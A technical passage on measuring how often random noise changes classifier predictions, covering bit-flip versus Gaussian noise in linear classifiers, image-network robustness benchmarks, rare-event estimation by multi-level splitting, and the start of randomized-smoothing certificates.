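A linear classifier with 101 weights, all equal to 1, gives a score of 11 to an input that splits 56 votes to 45. Flipping each bit with probability p = 0.05 lowers the mean score to 9.9 and gives it a standard deviation of 4.38. Zero is then 2.26 standard deviations from the mean, so the score changes sign at an approximate rate of 1.2%. Gaussian noise of equal variance has σ = √0.19, or 0.436, on each input. It gives the score the same standard deviation but leaves the mean at 11, which is 2.51 standard deviations from zero, so the rate is 0.6%. The 10% reduction in the mean score under bit flips thus doubles the rate.

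An attacker could change this result by flipping six of the 56 majority votes. On average, random noise flips about five votes, but they come from both sides, so the majority loses only about half a vote more than the minority does.

The binomial distribution gives an exact rate of 1.3% under flips, so the normal approximation is good here. It is much worse for rare events. At p = 0.01, the exact rate is about 1 in 70,000, but the approximation gives about 1 in 30 million.

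The approximation also fails when one feature has most of the weight, even if the flip rate is not small. The table uses p = 0.05 and σ = 0.436 throughout.

| Weights and input | Flips, exact | Flips, normal approximation | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 weights of 1, split 56 to 45 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| One weight of 30 and 101 of 1, with the small ones split 51 to 50 in the large one's favour | 5.0% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
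| One weight only | 5.0% | 1.9% | 1.1% |

In the second row, the prediction changes almost exactly when the heavy bit flips, which happens with probability p regardless of the other 101 bits. That flip moves the score from about +30 to about −30, so the score's distribution is far from normal.

Flips change more predictions than Gaussian noise in every row, but for some classifiers Gaussian noise can change more. Consider the score 3x₁ + x₂ + x₃. When every feature is 1 or −1, the sign of the score equals x₁, so the local rate under flips is 5% at every input. At the input (1, −1, −1), the score is only 1, and Gaussian noise changes the prediction 24% of the time. The average rate under Gaussian noise over all eight inputs is 7.1%. The weights on x₂ and x₃ never affect the prediction on a valid input, and they matter only when noise moves features off their two legal values. For such data,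 the Gaussian rate partly measures how the classifier behaves on inputs that can't occur.

The constant b also matters, because flips shrink the mean of the weighted sum but don't change b. As p approaches 0.5, the mean score approaches b for every input. The earlier three-bit rule that needs every bit to be positive has the score x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2. At p = 0.25, the mean score for the all-positive input is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. This negative mean is consistent with the earlier finding that this noise changes the input's label more often than not. Under Gaussian noise, by contrast, the local rate of a linear classifier stays below 50% at any noise scale.

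### The same classification probability

For a linear classifier with unequal weights, the exact rate under flips is a sum over 2ⁿ patterns of flipped bits. *Don't Fear the Bit Flips* (Sala, Kabir and colleagues, 2017) gives a fast way to approximate it. The paper deals with features corrupted after training by errors in cheap or low-power memory. It defines the "same classification probability" as the probability that a classifier gives the same output for the true and corrupted features. This equals 1 minus the local rate for a fixed input, and 1 minus the average rate for a random input. Each feature may have its own flip probability pᵢ.

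The classifier is naïve Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class and picks the more probable class given the observed features and how common each class is. Taking logarithms turns this comparison into a linear score. Flipping feature i adds a fixed amount Dᵢ to the score. If the original score is positive, the prediction stays the same when the original score plus the Dᵢ of the flipped features is still positive.

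To collect the probabilities of these sums, Sala and colleagues multiply one factor for each feature:

G(z) = Π ((1 − pᵢ) + pᵢ z^Dᵢ).

Expanding the product gives one term for each pattern of flips. Each term's coefficient is the probability of its pattern, and its exponent of z is the resulting change in the score. Adding the coefficients of all terms with large enough exponents gives the same classification probability.

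In the 101-vote example, a flip changes the score by −2 for the 56 majority votes and by +2 for the other 45, so

G(z) = (0.95 + 0.05z⁻²)⁵⁶ (0.95 + 0.05z²)⁴⁵.

Most of the 2¹⁰¹ patterns share an exponent with many others, so merging those with the same exponent leaves only 102 terms. The coefficients of the terms with exponents above −11 add up to 98.7%, and the remaining 1.3% matches the exact rate.

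With unequal weights, the exponents are arbitrary real numbers and almost no terms merge. Sala and colleagues therefore round the Dᵢ to k evenly spaced values. G then becomes an ordinary polynomial in two variables, one for the sum of the rounded values and one for the number of flips. The fast Fourier transform multiplies such polynomials quickly, so for a fixed k the number of operations grows like n² log n instead of 2ⁿ.

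The rounding can put a pattern on the wrong side of the threshold. Shifting the grid so that the threshold falls between two cells ensures that no single flip is misjudged, which leaves a worst-case error of order p² when all flip probabilities equal p. Checking every pattern of up to m flips exactly reduces the error to order p^(m+1), but requires computation of order nᵐ. The approximation was compared with the exact value on records of 16 yes/no votes in the US Congress, from which the classifier predicts a politician's party. With 16 votes, it is still feasible to list all 65,536 patterns.

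#### Less noise can mean more changes

Sala and colleagues also prove that reducing the noise on one feature can make a prediction less stable. If a feature votes against the current prediction, flipping it can only help that prediction. In the 101-vote example, removing all noise from the 45 minority votes while leaving the 56 majority votes as they are raises the local rate from 1.3% to 6.0%, because flips in the minority no longer compensate for flips in the majority.

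This result applies to individual inputs. Averaged over uniformly random inputs, reducing the noise on a feature never raises the rate. When features have separate flip probabilities, the noise-stability formula multiplies each squared Fourier coefficient by the product of the bit correlations of its features. Each term stays the same or grows as the noise falls.

A designer can protect chosen bits by storing extra copies of them and taking a majority vote. Sala and colleagues add copies two at a time, always to the feature where their approximation gives the greatest benefit. They tested this on film reviews with 20 binary features and a flip probability of 0.2. When some features were much more informative than others, an average of two extra copies per feature brought the rate down to 12.6% if spread evenly and 10.2% if allocated by their method. With ten extra copies per feature, the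 rates were 0.16% and 0.08%. When the features were of similar importance, the even allocation's rate was only about 15% higher than the optimised one's.

### Averaging over inputs

An average rate is taken over random inputs as well as random noise. For Gaussian inputs, let every feature of x be an independent standard normal variable, let b = 0, and scale the weights so that ‖w‖ = 1. The score of x is then standard normal. The noisy score has variance 1 + σ², and its correlation with the original score is 1/√(1 + σ²).

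Two such scores have opposite signs with probability θ/π, where θ is the angle whose cosine is their correlation. This is Sheppard's formula, which Bun (2022) proves geometrically in *Central Limit Theorem and Majority*. The proof uses two unit vectors in the plane at angle θ and a random point from a two-dimensional standard normal distribution. Up to positive scaling, the two scores behave like the point's projections onto the two vectors. The signs of the projections depend only on the point's direction, and every direction is equally likely. The signs are opposite for directions in two arcs of angle θ each, which together make up a fraction θ/π of the circle.

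An angle whose cosine is 1/√(1 + σ²) has tangent σ, so

average rate = arctan(σ)/π.

At σ = 0.436 this is 13.1%, far above the 0.6% for the 56–45 input with the same noise, because many inputs are close to the boundary. A random input's distance from the boundary is the absolute value of a standard normal variable, so 68% of inputs lie within distance 1, no matter how many features there are.

The weights do not appear in this formula either. A standard normal distribution is the same in every direction, so a classifier that uses one feature has the same average rate as one that uses a thousand.

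For uniformly random bits, the weights do matter. O'Donnell extends the previous section's limiting rate for majority under flips, arccos(ρ)/π, to any linear classifier with b = 0 and no large weight. If the squared weights sum to 1 and no weight exceeds τ in absolute value, the classifier's noise stability differs from (2/π) arcsin ρ, which corresponds to a rate of arccos(ρ)/π, by at most a constant times τ/√(1 − ρ²). This bound weakens as ρ approaches 1, so when there is less noise, the weights must be smaller to guarantee the same accuracy.

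The two formulas agree when σ = √(1 − ρ²)/ρ, because both then correspond to the same angle. For p = 0.05 this gives σ = 0.484, the value in the next table.

| Inputs and noise | Average rate, many small weights | Average rate, one weight |
|---|---|---|
| Random bits, flips with p = 0.05 | 14.4% | 5.0% |
| Random bits, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.484 | 14.4% | 1.9% |
| Standard normal inputs, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.484 | 14.4% | 14.4% |

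With many small weights, the rates are the same whether the inputs are bits or normal variables, and whether the noise flips or shifts them. With one weight, the rates range from 1.9% to 14.4%. A random bit is always at distance 1 from the boundary of a one-feature classifier, while a standard normal feature is often much closer.

Linear classifiers with large weights or a nonzero b are still fairly stable. O'Donnell proves that any linear classifier on uniform bits has at least half its Fourier weight at levels 0 and 1. Its noise stability is therefore at least ρ/2, and its average rate at p = 0.05 is at most 27.5%, compared with 43.9% for a parity of 20 bits. The textbook also includes Chow's theorem, which states that the mean output and the n coefficients at level 1 completely identify a linear classifier on n bits. In principle, those n + 1 numbers determine its rate at every p, though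 the theorem doesn't show how to calculate it.

### The invariance principle

The first column of the table illustrates a general result. In *Noise stability of functions with low influences*, Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz prove an invariance principle for polynomials of bounded degree in independent random variables, where no variable appears squared and each has only a small influence on the result. Under mild conditions, such a polynomial has nearly the same distribution whether its inputs are random bits, normal variables or something else with the same mean and variance.

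A linear score is a polynomial of degree 1, and in this case the principle amounts to the central limit theorem, the result that a sum of many small independent terms is approximately normal. The principle also covers scores with products of features, for which the limiting distribution need not be normal. For example, the sum of xᵢxⱼ over all pairs of features has a shifted chi-square distribution as its limit, which is the distribution of a squared normal variable minus a constant. Mossel and colleagues show that the principle holds without a bound on the degree if one first smooths the polynomial slightly.

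In its simplest form, the principle compares averages of smooth functions of the score. Prediction-change rates depend on the sign of the score, which jumps at zero, so they require an extension of the principle. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, this extension approximates the jump with a smooth function. The approximation is poor very close to the threshold, so the extension also needs anti-concentration, meaning that the score of a Gaussian input seldom lands there.

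For linear scores, the Berry–Esseen theorem bounds the error of the normal approximation. For independent terms with mean 0 and total variance 1, O'Donnell gives the bound as 0.56 times the sum of the terms' mean cubed absolute values. The probability that the sum of the terms falls below any given value differs from the normal probability by at most this bound. For the 56–45 vote at p = 0.05, the bound is 23 percentage points, while the actual error was about 0.1 points. With equal weights, the classifier would need more than 5 million features for the theorem to guarantee an error that small. The approximation is often much more accurate than the theorem guarantees, but an auditor who relies on it for a small rate should check it by sampling or by multiplying out G(z).

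The principle fails when one feature supplies most of the variance in the score, because the score then keeps roughly the shape of that feature's distribution. The scores of random inputs form two clusters if the feature is a bit and a single hump if it is normal. Adding more features helps only if they take over some of the variance. In the earlier example with one weight of 30, the other 101 features together supply only 10% of the variance.

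With very few features, even nearly equal weights don't protect a classifier from bit flips. Sala and colleagues give the example of a naïve Bayes classifier with two features, one of which matches the class 90% of the time and the other 89%. Their weights differ by only about 5%, but the first feature decides the class whenever the two disagree, so the output always matches it. At a flip probability of 0.1, the probability that the classification stays the same is therefore 0.900. Adding four copies of the first feature raises this to 0.991, while adding four copies of the second doesn't change it.

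Influences can also be large when no feature has more influence than the others. In the parity of 20 bits, every bit has influence 1, the highest possible value, so the principle doesn't apply to replacing those bits with normal variables.

### Converting between p and σ

For features coded as −1 and +1, there are at least three reasonable ways to convert a flip probability to a Gaussian noise scale, each suited to a different question.

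| | Formula | p = 0.01 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same variance in each feature | σ = 2√(p(1 − p)) | 0.199 | 0.436 | 0.800 |
| Same average rate with many small weights and b = 0 | σ = 2√(p(1 − p))/(1 − 2p) | 0.203 | 0.484 | 1.333 |
| Same flip probability after rounding | p = Φ(−1/σ) | 0.430 | 0.608 | 1.188 |

Matching the variance does not account for the shrinking of the score, which makes little difference at p = 0.01 but matters at p = 0.20. The second conversion corrects for this. O'Donnell avoids the problem by defining Gaussian noise as ρx + √(1 − ρ²)g, where g is an independent standard normal vector. This noise shrinks the input by the same factor as bit flips do and leaves the variance of a standard normal input unchanged.

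A system that receives bits through a noisy channel may round each one to ±1 before classifying. If xᵢ is +1, its noisy value rounds to −1 only when the noise is below −1, which has probability Φ(−1/σ). By symmetry, a bit of −1 flips with the same probability. Gaussian noise followed by rounding is therefore exactly bit-flip noise, whatever the classifier's weights.

Rounding makes the most difference to a classifier with many small weights. At σ = 0.436, it turns the Gaussian noise into bit flips with p = 0.011, and the average rate falls from 13.1% to 6.7% because rounding removes any noise too small to flip a bit. For a classifier that copies a single bit, the rate is 1.1% with or without rounding, because the classifier only takes the sign of that feature anyway.

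All these values of σ are for features coded as −1 and +1. With 0 and 1, the two values are half as far apart, so each σ in the table would be half as large, and rounding at 0.5 flips a bit with probability p = Φ(−1/(2σ)). Noise with σ = 0.5 flips 2.3% of rounded bits when features are coded as −1 and +1, and 15.9% when they are coded as 0 and 1.

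## Image classifiers in Gaussian noise

A linear classifier has a flat boundary between its labels, so a short formula gives its local rate under Gaussian noise. A neural network's boundaries can curve, and no equally simple formula gives its rate, so researchers estimate it by adding noise to pictures, running the network on them and counting the results.

Most of this work uses three collections of labelled images. MNIST contains 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes. Many networks take these photographs as 224-by-224-pixel inputs, each with 150,528 continuous features.

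### Setting up the measurement

Image files usually store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255. Most researchers divide it by 255, so σ = 0.1 on the resulting scale is the same noise as σ = 25.5 on the original. Networks often then subtract the average brightness and divide by the standard deviation, which is typically about a quarter of the full range. Noise with σ = 0.1 is only about a quarter as strong when added after that step as when added before it.

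A tester can fix σ and measure the error rate for each image, or fix the error rate and search for the σ that produces it. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, often fix the error rate at 1%. Each image then has its own σ, and a higher value means a more robust prediction. The tester also doesn't have to find one σ that suits every image.

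Noise pushes some pixels below 0 or above 1, and the tester has to decide whether to clip them back to the valid range. The formulas for linear classifiers apply to unclipped noise. Clipping has almost no effect on a mid-grey pixel at σ = 0.1, because the limits are five standard deviations away. For a black pixel, clipping sets every negative draw to zero, which halves the mean squared noise and brightens the pixel by 0.4σ on average. MNIST images are black or white nearly everywhere, so clipping reduces the L2 norm of the noise by up to 29% and turns the background slightly grey.

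Saving the noisy image also rounds each pixel to one of 256 values. The steps between these values are small compared with σ = 0.1, and Franceschi and colleagues predict from their analysis that image networks are highly robust to this rounding. Compression is more harmful, as the ImageNet results below show.

The number of draws needed depends on whether the tester wants an average rate or a local one. One noisy copy of each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images is enough to estimate an average rate of 20% with a typical error of 0.4 percentage points. Local rates need many copies of the same image. Ford and colleagues used 1,000 per image in one experiment, which gives a typical error of 0.3 percentage points for a rate of 1%. Smaller rates are easy to miss, because 1,000 draws will include no changed prediction 37% of the time if the true rate is 1 in 1,000. For a network that Ford and colleagues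 trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images had an error rate of at least 1 in 1,000.

#### Counting errors or changes

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced two tests. ImageNet-C measures how often a network mislabels corrupted images, and ImageNet-P measures how often its label changes under much weaker disturbances. The Gaussian-noise part of ImageNet-P consists of sequences of more than 30 frames. The first frame is a clean image, and each later frame is that image with a little fresh noise. The score is an average prediction-change rate, the fraction of noisy frames that the network labels differently from the clean frame. Hendrycks and Dietterich call this score the "flip probability", but it is unrelated to the flip probability p of bit-flip noise.

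For most other disturbances in ImageNet-P, such as a slow rotation, the score measures how often the label changes from one frame to the next. A label that changes once and stays changed therefore counts only once.

The average rate at which noise changes a network's predictions is at least as large as the drop in accuracy, because a prediction must change to go from right on the clean image to wrong on the noisy one. Ford and colleagues report that Inception v3, an ImageNet network, correctly labels 75.9% of clean images and 40.3% of images with Gaussian noise, so the noise changes at least 35.6% of its predictions. The true figure is probably higher, because some predictions change from one wrong label to another, and a few change from wrong to right.

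### Mostly random noise

For linear classifiers, random noise has to be longer than the worst-case distance D by a factor of order √d to change the prediction. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) asked whether this also holds for networks. They measure random robustness as a distance instead of a rate, by moving the image forwards or backwards along one random direction until the label changes.

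If the boundary is flat, the median of this distance is about 1.5√d times D. The mean is infinite because some directions are almost parallel to the boundary and reach it only very far away.

They also study a mixture of random and worst-case noise, which they call the semi-random regime. It starts from m random directions and searches all their combinations for the shortest change that alters the label. With m = 1 the noise is purely random, and with m = d the search covers the whole space and finds the worst case. For a flat boundary and large m, the distance is close to

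√(d/m) · D.

When m is at least 250, a two-class linear classifier stays within about 15% of this value with at least 90% probability. Searching a random 1% of the dimensions therefore finds a change only about ten times as long as the worst case, and that change may still be too faint to notice.

#### The curvature condition

To extend the result to networks, Fawzi and colleagues need a measure of how sharply a boundary bends. At each point of the boundary, they find the largest ball that touches it there and lies entirely on one side. They do the same on the other side and keep the smaller radius. R is the smallest of these radii over the whole boundary, and the curvature is 1/R. A flat boundary has infinite R.

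The √(d/m) rule then holds to within a factor of about 1.5 for large m, if R is at least roughly 5(d/m) times D. This condition applies to the boundaries between the predicted class and the classes closest to it, but not to the corners where several classes meet, which are sharp even for linear classifiers.

This is a strong requirement. A search through 1% of the dimensions needs a radius of 500D, and a single random direction in a 224 by 224 colour image needs more than 750,000D. Fawzi and colleagues could not calculate R for real networks, so they drew two-dimensional slices through the boundaries. The curves in these slices suggest that the condition would hold for m as small as d/1,000, or about 150 directions for such an image. That supports the rule for mostly random noise but leaves the purely random case unproven.

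They also measured the distances directly on 1,000 test images per network. The table gives the average distance to a changed label as a multiple of the worst-case distance.

| Network and images | Search in ¼ of the dimensions | Search in 1/16 | Search in 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction for a flat boundary | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 2.0 | 4.0 | 10.5 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 11.0 |
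| VGG-F, ImageNet | 2.0 | 4.1 | 10.4 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 2.0 | 4.1 | 10.4 |

The agreement is remarkably good for a formula that uses nothing about the network except D. But even the smallest searches in the table cover about 1,500 directions for an ImageNet picture, so the table has no results for purely random noise. Both distances in each ratio are only the shortest that a search algorithm could find.

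Noise with a recognizable structure can work in the same way. Fawzi and colleagues searched combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", drawn at random positions and in random sizes. There were 1/228 as many patterns as dimensions, so for truly random patterns the rule predicts a distance of about 15D. They found a combination that was too faint to see but changed the label of a photograph.

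### The half-space test

Ford and colleagues used the linear formula in reverse, to predict the distance to the nearest error from the error rate in noise. They assumed that the noise never changes the true label. If the boundary is flat, the errors around an image are all the points on the far side of a plane. If the error rate is r, the nearest error is then at distance zσ from the image, where Φ(−z) = r as before.

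For an error rate of 1%, z is 2.33, so at σ = 0.1 the nearest error is 0.23 away. The noise vector has a length of about 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 39 for a 224 by 224 colour image, and the second length is nearly 170 times the distance to the nearest error.

To test the relation, they found the σ at which each test image had a 1% error rate. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly takes a small step towards a wrong label while staying within a set distance of the original image. They compared ordinary networks, networks trained on noisy images, and a CIFAR-10 network trained on images produced by such attacks (adversarial training).

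Most images lay close to the line that the half-space relation predicts. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and its nearest errors were further away than predicted. However, the attack stopped at distance 1, so the test could not measure larger distances. An attack that misses the nearest error also overestimates the distance to that error.

Ford and colleagues conclude that small adversarial changes are unsurprising, given how many errors networks make in noise. This seems right for typical images, but the relation can be misleading for individual ones. At σ = 0.08, noise turned one photograph of a panda into a "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The relation predicts that the nearest poodle error is at distance 0.246, reasonably close to the 0.189 found by an attack. But an attack that could aim for any class found an "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. A flat boundary that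 close would change the label of 38% of noisy copies. With many classes, a low rate of change to one label therefore doesn't rule out nearby errors with other labels.

#### A bound without flat boundaries

Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which makes no assumption about the classifier. If noisy copies of x fall in any given set of images with probability r, where r is below ½, then the median distance from a noisy copy to that set is at most zσ, with the same z as before. The distance equals zσ only when the set is a half-space. If 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1 are errors, then at least half of all noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, whatever the shape of the decision boundary.

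The set can also contain every image whose label differs from the original prediction, so the theorem applies directly to how often noise changes the prediction. However, it concerns distances from the noisy copies, and the clean image could be further from the set. Ford and colleagues estimated the median distance for five networks and found that it was already close to the theoretical maximum. Making noisy images harder to attack therefore requires lowering these networks' error rates in noise.

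#### A network that thresholds its input

One adversarially trained MNIST network breaks the pattern. It resists small attacks better than an ordinary network but does worse in random noise:

| | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean digits | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Accuracy with Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Accuracy with pepper noise, which blackens random pixels | 81.4% | 27.5% |

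Ford and colleagues attribute this to thresholding, in which the network effectively rounds each pixel to black or white. An attacker limited to small changes per pixel then achieves nothing, because the changes are too small to push any pixel across the threshold. Gaussian noise has no such limit, so some pixels do cross. Thresholding at 0.5 turns Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3 into bit flips in 4.8% of black and white pixels, or about 37 of the 784 in a digit.

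Gaussian noise can also expose false claims of robustness. Several published defences seemed to stop attacks only because they made the attack's search fail, while misclassified images still existed close to the originals. None of the defences of this kind that Ford and colleagues tested improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Testing with random noise involves no search, so a defence cannot pass by making a search fail.

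### Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C has 15 types of corruption, including three kinds of noise as well as blur, weather and digital effects, each at five levels of severity. For each type, a network's score is its total error over the five levels divided by that of AlexNet, a network from 2012, times 100. Lower scores are better. Hendrycks and Dietterich report these results for networks trained only on clean images:

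| Network | Error on clean images | Gaussian noise | Motion blur | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8% | 107 | 101 | 97 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 97 | 93 | 84 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 87 | 87 | 78 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 89 | 90 | 75 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8% | 82 | 84 | 69 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 80 | 78 | 66 |

ResNet-50 makes 45% fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images but only 20% fewer in Gaussian noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also compare how much each network's error rises above its clean level. Averaged over all 15 types of image corruption they test, the rise for ResNet-50 is 105% of the rise for AlexNet. They conclude that robustness had barely changed.

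That comparison slightly disadvantages accurate networks, because they have more correct answers to lose. A classifier that gave every image the same label would lose almost none. Still, some later designs improved on both measures. ResNeXt-101, a larger network, has a clean error of 21.0%, and its error rises only 80% as much as AlexNet's.

Networks can also rank differently by errors than by changed predictions. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network, lowered VGG-19's error scores on ImageNet-C but made its predictions less stable on ImageNet-P. The VGG networks were as stable on ImageNet-P as the more accurate ResNets, and sometimes more so.

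#### The effect of saving as JPEG

The public ImageNet-C images are lightly compressed JPEG files, so compression has altered their Gaussian noise. Ford and colleagues compared these files with the same corruptions applied in memory, without compression. People can hardly see the difference between the two sets, but one version of Inception v3, trained on noisy images, correctly classified 57% of the uncompressed images with the strongest Gaussian noise and only 10% of the compressed ones.

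Across all five severities, training on noise raised accuracy in Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5% when the noisy images were kept in memory, but only from 36.6% to 40.3% when they were saved as JPEG files. The network's robustness was specific to noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, and compression removes that independence. Compression alone does not explain the smaller gain, because the noise-trained network correctly classified 63.6% of images that had only been JPEG-compressed, often much more heavily.

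#### A more recent model

Gaussian noise still causes errors in CLIP, a newer type of model that learns from pictures paired with text. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that edit a model's internal representation of images, includes tests of CLIP on ImageNet-C. Accuracy fell visibly from severity 3 under Gaussian noise and from severity 4 under shot noise, the random variation in the amount of light that reaches a sensor. These were the only corruptions that lowered accuracy consistently across the versions of CLIP.

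The benchmark leaves out severity 5 because the damage at that level often hides the object. Changing the prediction may then be the correct response, so counting errors or changed predictions would reveal little about the classifier. The results cover a small number of visual concepts, so they cannot be used to compare CLIP's overall robustness with that of the older networks.

### From Gaussian noise to blur, fog and cameras

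The ImageNet-C table ranks its seven networks in the same order for Gaussian noise and motion blur, so among these networks the noise score predicts robustness to motion blur well. The ranking for fog differs from the noise ranking in two places and exactly matches the ranking by clean error, so an auditor would have learned more about robustness to fog from ordinary accuracy than from a noise test.

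The link is much weaker in networks trained on noise. Ford and colleagues trained Inception v3 on images with Gaussian noise of random strength, up to σ = 0.4, and compared it with the ordinary version. These accuracies are averaged over the five severities, with the corruptions applied in memory.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Trained on Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3% | 67.5% |
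| Shot noise | 38.7% | 67.5% |
| Impulse noise (random extreme pixels) | 38.0% | 66.4% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 26.4% | 39.4% |
| Out-of-focus blur | 40.3% | 43.4% |
| Zoom blur | 31.6% | 33.0% |
| Brightness | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Low contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% |

Training on Gaussian noise improved accuracy almost equally on all three kinds of noise, improved it unevenly on blur, and reduced it on fog and low contrast. The reductions were larger on CIFAR-10. At the most severe loss of contrast, the ordinary network was 85.7% accurate, while a network trained with noise up to σ = 0.1 was 19.4% accurate. Guessing would give 10%. A plausible reason is that training on noise teaches a network to ignore small differences between pixels, and in a low-contrast picture all the differences are small.

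A good Gaussian-noise score can therefore come from general accuracy, which carries over to other corruptions, or from training on noise, which may not. An auditor who knows only the score cannot tell which. The same problem applies to other methods that target Gaussian noise directly. Alfadly and colleagues, for example, train networks with an approximate formula for their average output under noise. In most of their experiments, this improved robustness more than adding 3 to 21 times as many noisy training images, but they were also aiming for robustness to Gaussian noise.

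*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an earlier account of ImageNet-C, found that results on corrupted images of 32 by 32 pixels do not predict robustness on larger ones. The CIFAR-10 figures, which come from images of that size, may therefore be a poor guide to robustness on larger photographs.

None of these experiments used noise from a real camera. Gaussian noise resembles the noise in photos taken in dim light, and the near-identical gains for shot noise suggest that robustness to one carries over to the other. But the shot noise in ImageNet-C is also computer-generated, and cameras commonly save pictures as JPEGs. On the compressed images, noise training's advantage on shot noise fell from 29 points to less than 5. Until someone repeats the comparison on real low-light photographs, a Gaussian-noise score is weak evidence of how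 well a classifier handles sensor noise.

### Rates too small for plain sampling

Estimating a rate r with a typical error of r/10 takes about 100/r draws with plain sampling. That is 10,000 draws for a rate of 1% and 100 million for a rate of one in a million. Small rates matter when a system makes many predictions or when one mistake has very serious consequences.

Extrapolating a tiny error rate from a larger σ with the half-space relation takes little compute, but even a slightly curved decision boundary can change that rate by a large factor.

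Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimate small rates directly with a technique called multi-level splitting, which dates from work on particle physics in 1951. It uses the numerical scores that a network gives to each class. For a noisy copy, let s be the highest score of any other class minus the score of the original class. The prediction has changed when s reaches zero. Most noisy copies have a strongly negative s, and the method moves towards zero in stages:

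1. Draw N noisy copies of the image and calculate s for each.
2. Set a level that the top 10% of the copies reach, and discard the rest.
3. Duplicate the survivors at random until there are N copies again.
4. Move each copy through many small random steps. Reject any step that takes s below the level, and accept the others with probabilities that preserve the original noise distribution above that level.
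5. Return to step 2, and stop when the level reaches zero.

At each stage, the method estimates the probability of reaching the next level from the current one, and it multiplies these probabilities to get the rate. For a rate of 3 in 10 million, it goes through six stages with a probability of 0.1 each and a last one with a probability of 0.3, so no single stage involves a rare event.

The small random steps account for most of the computation. One of the experiments used 10,000 copies and 1,000 steps each, so every stage took 10 million runs of the network. Plain sampling needs far fewer runs to estimate a rate of 1%. But estimating a rate of 10⁻¹² takes about twelve stages, or 120 million runs, while plain sampling would need 10¹⁴.

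Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. An exact method had shown that 172 of 500 statements about the network's behaviour were false for at least some inputs. Splitting found a counterexample to each of the 172, including 8 for which plain sampling with 10 billion draws found none. It typically took 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, splitting's estimates agreed with those from plain sampling wherever the rate was large enough to compare. One estimate for a CIFAR-100 network with about two million weights took 5 to 15 minutes.

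These image tests used uniform noise, which changes each pixel by at most a fixed amount ε. The method can also use Gaussian noise, but the tests do not show how many steps it would then need. Too few steps bias the estimate, and CIFAR-10 needed more steps than MNIST, which has about a quarter as many features. The proof that the method is unbiased does not cover bit-flip noise, because it requires s to vary continuously and a finite number of binary inputs can produce only a finite number of values.

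If a network never changes its prediction, the level never reaches zero, so Webb and colleagues stop once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report a rate of zero. In one experiment the minimum was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹. A reported rate of zero is only statistical evidence, so an attacker might still find a counterexample.

In the same experiment, an MNIST network was trained to resist changes of up to ε = 0.1 per pixel. Its robustness to noise with ε = 0.2 improved throughout training, but its robustness to noise with ε = 0.3 began to fall after about 20 passes through the training data, a difference that measuring the rate at only one noise size would not have shown.

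*Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020) addresses the problem for random forests as well as networks. Access may be a bigger obstacle for an auditor than computing time, because splitting needs the class scores to identify which noisy copies are close to changing class, and a system that returns only a label does not provide them.

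## From noisy votes to guarantees

Randomized smoothing uses noise to guarantee that a prediction is robust, as well as to test the classifier. It classifies many noisy copies of an input and chooses the majority label. If the majority is large enough, there is a proof, called a certificate, that no small change to the input can reverse the result.

The voting rule is the smoothed classifier g, which appeared earlier as the best predictor for flipped bit strings. It returns the label that the original classifier, now called the base classifier, gives most often to noisy copies of x. Let q be the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy that label. If it also gives x that label, q is 1 minus the local rate.

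Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certify an input in four steps:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of x and note the most common label.
2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. From this count, calculate a lower bound on q that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above ½, convert it into a certified distance. Otherwise, abstain.

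The second step needs new draws because the winning label in a small sample has often received slightly more votes than it would on average. Counting the same draws again would overstate q.

### The Gaussian certificate

Suppose an attacker changes an image from x to x + δ. We know only that the base classifier gives label A to noisy copies of x with probability q. The smoothed classifier keeps label A at x + δ if more than half of the noisy copies of x + δ also get A. The proof therefore uses the worst base classifier consistent with q, which is the one that gives A least often to noisy copies of x + δ.

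Any image z could be a noisy copy of either x or x + δ. The ratio of the two probability densities at z is

exp((‖δ‖² − 2δ·(z − x)) / (2σ²)).

The worst base classifier has to give label A to images whose total probability around x is q. The probability of A around x + δ is lowest when these are the images with the highest ratio, because they contribute a lot of probability around x and little around x + δ. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about the best way to test one hypothesis against another, uses this argument.

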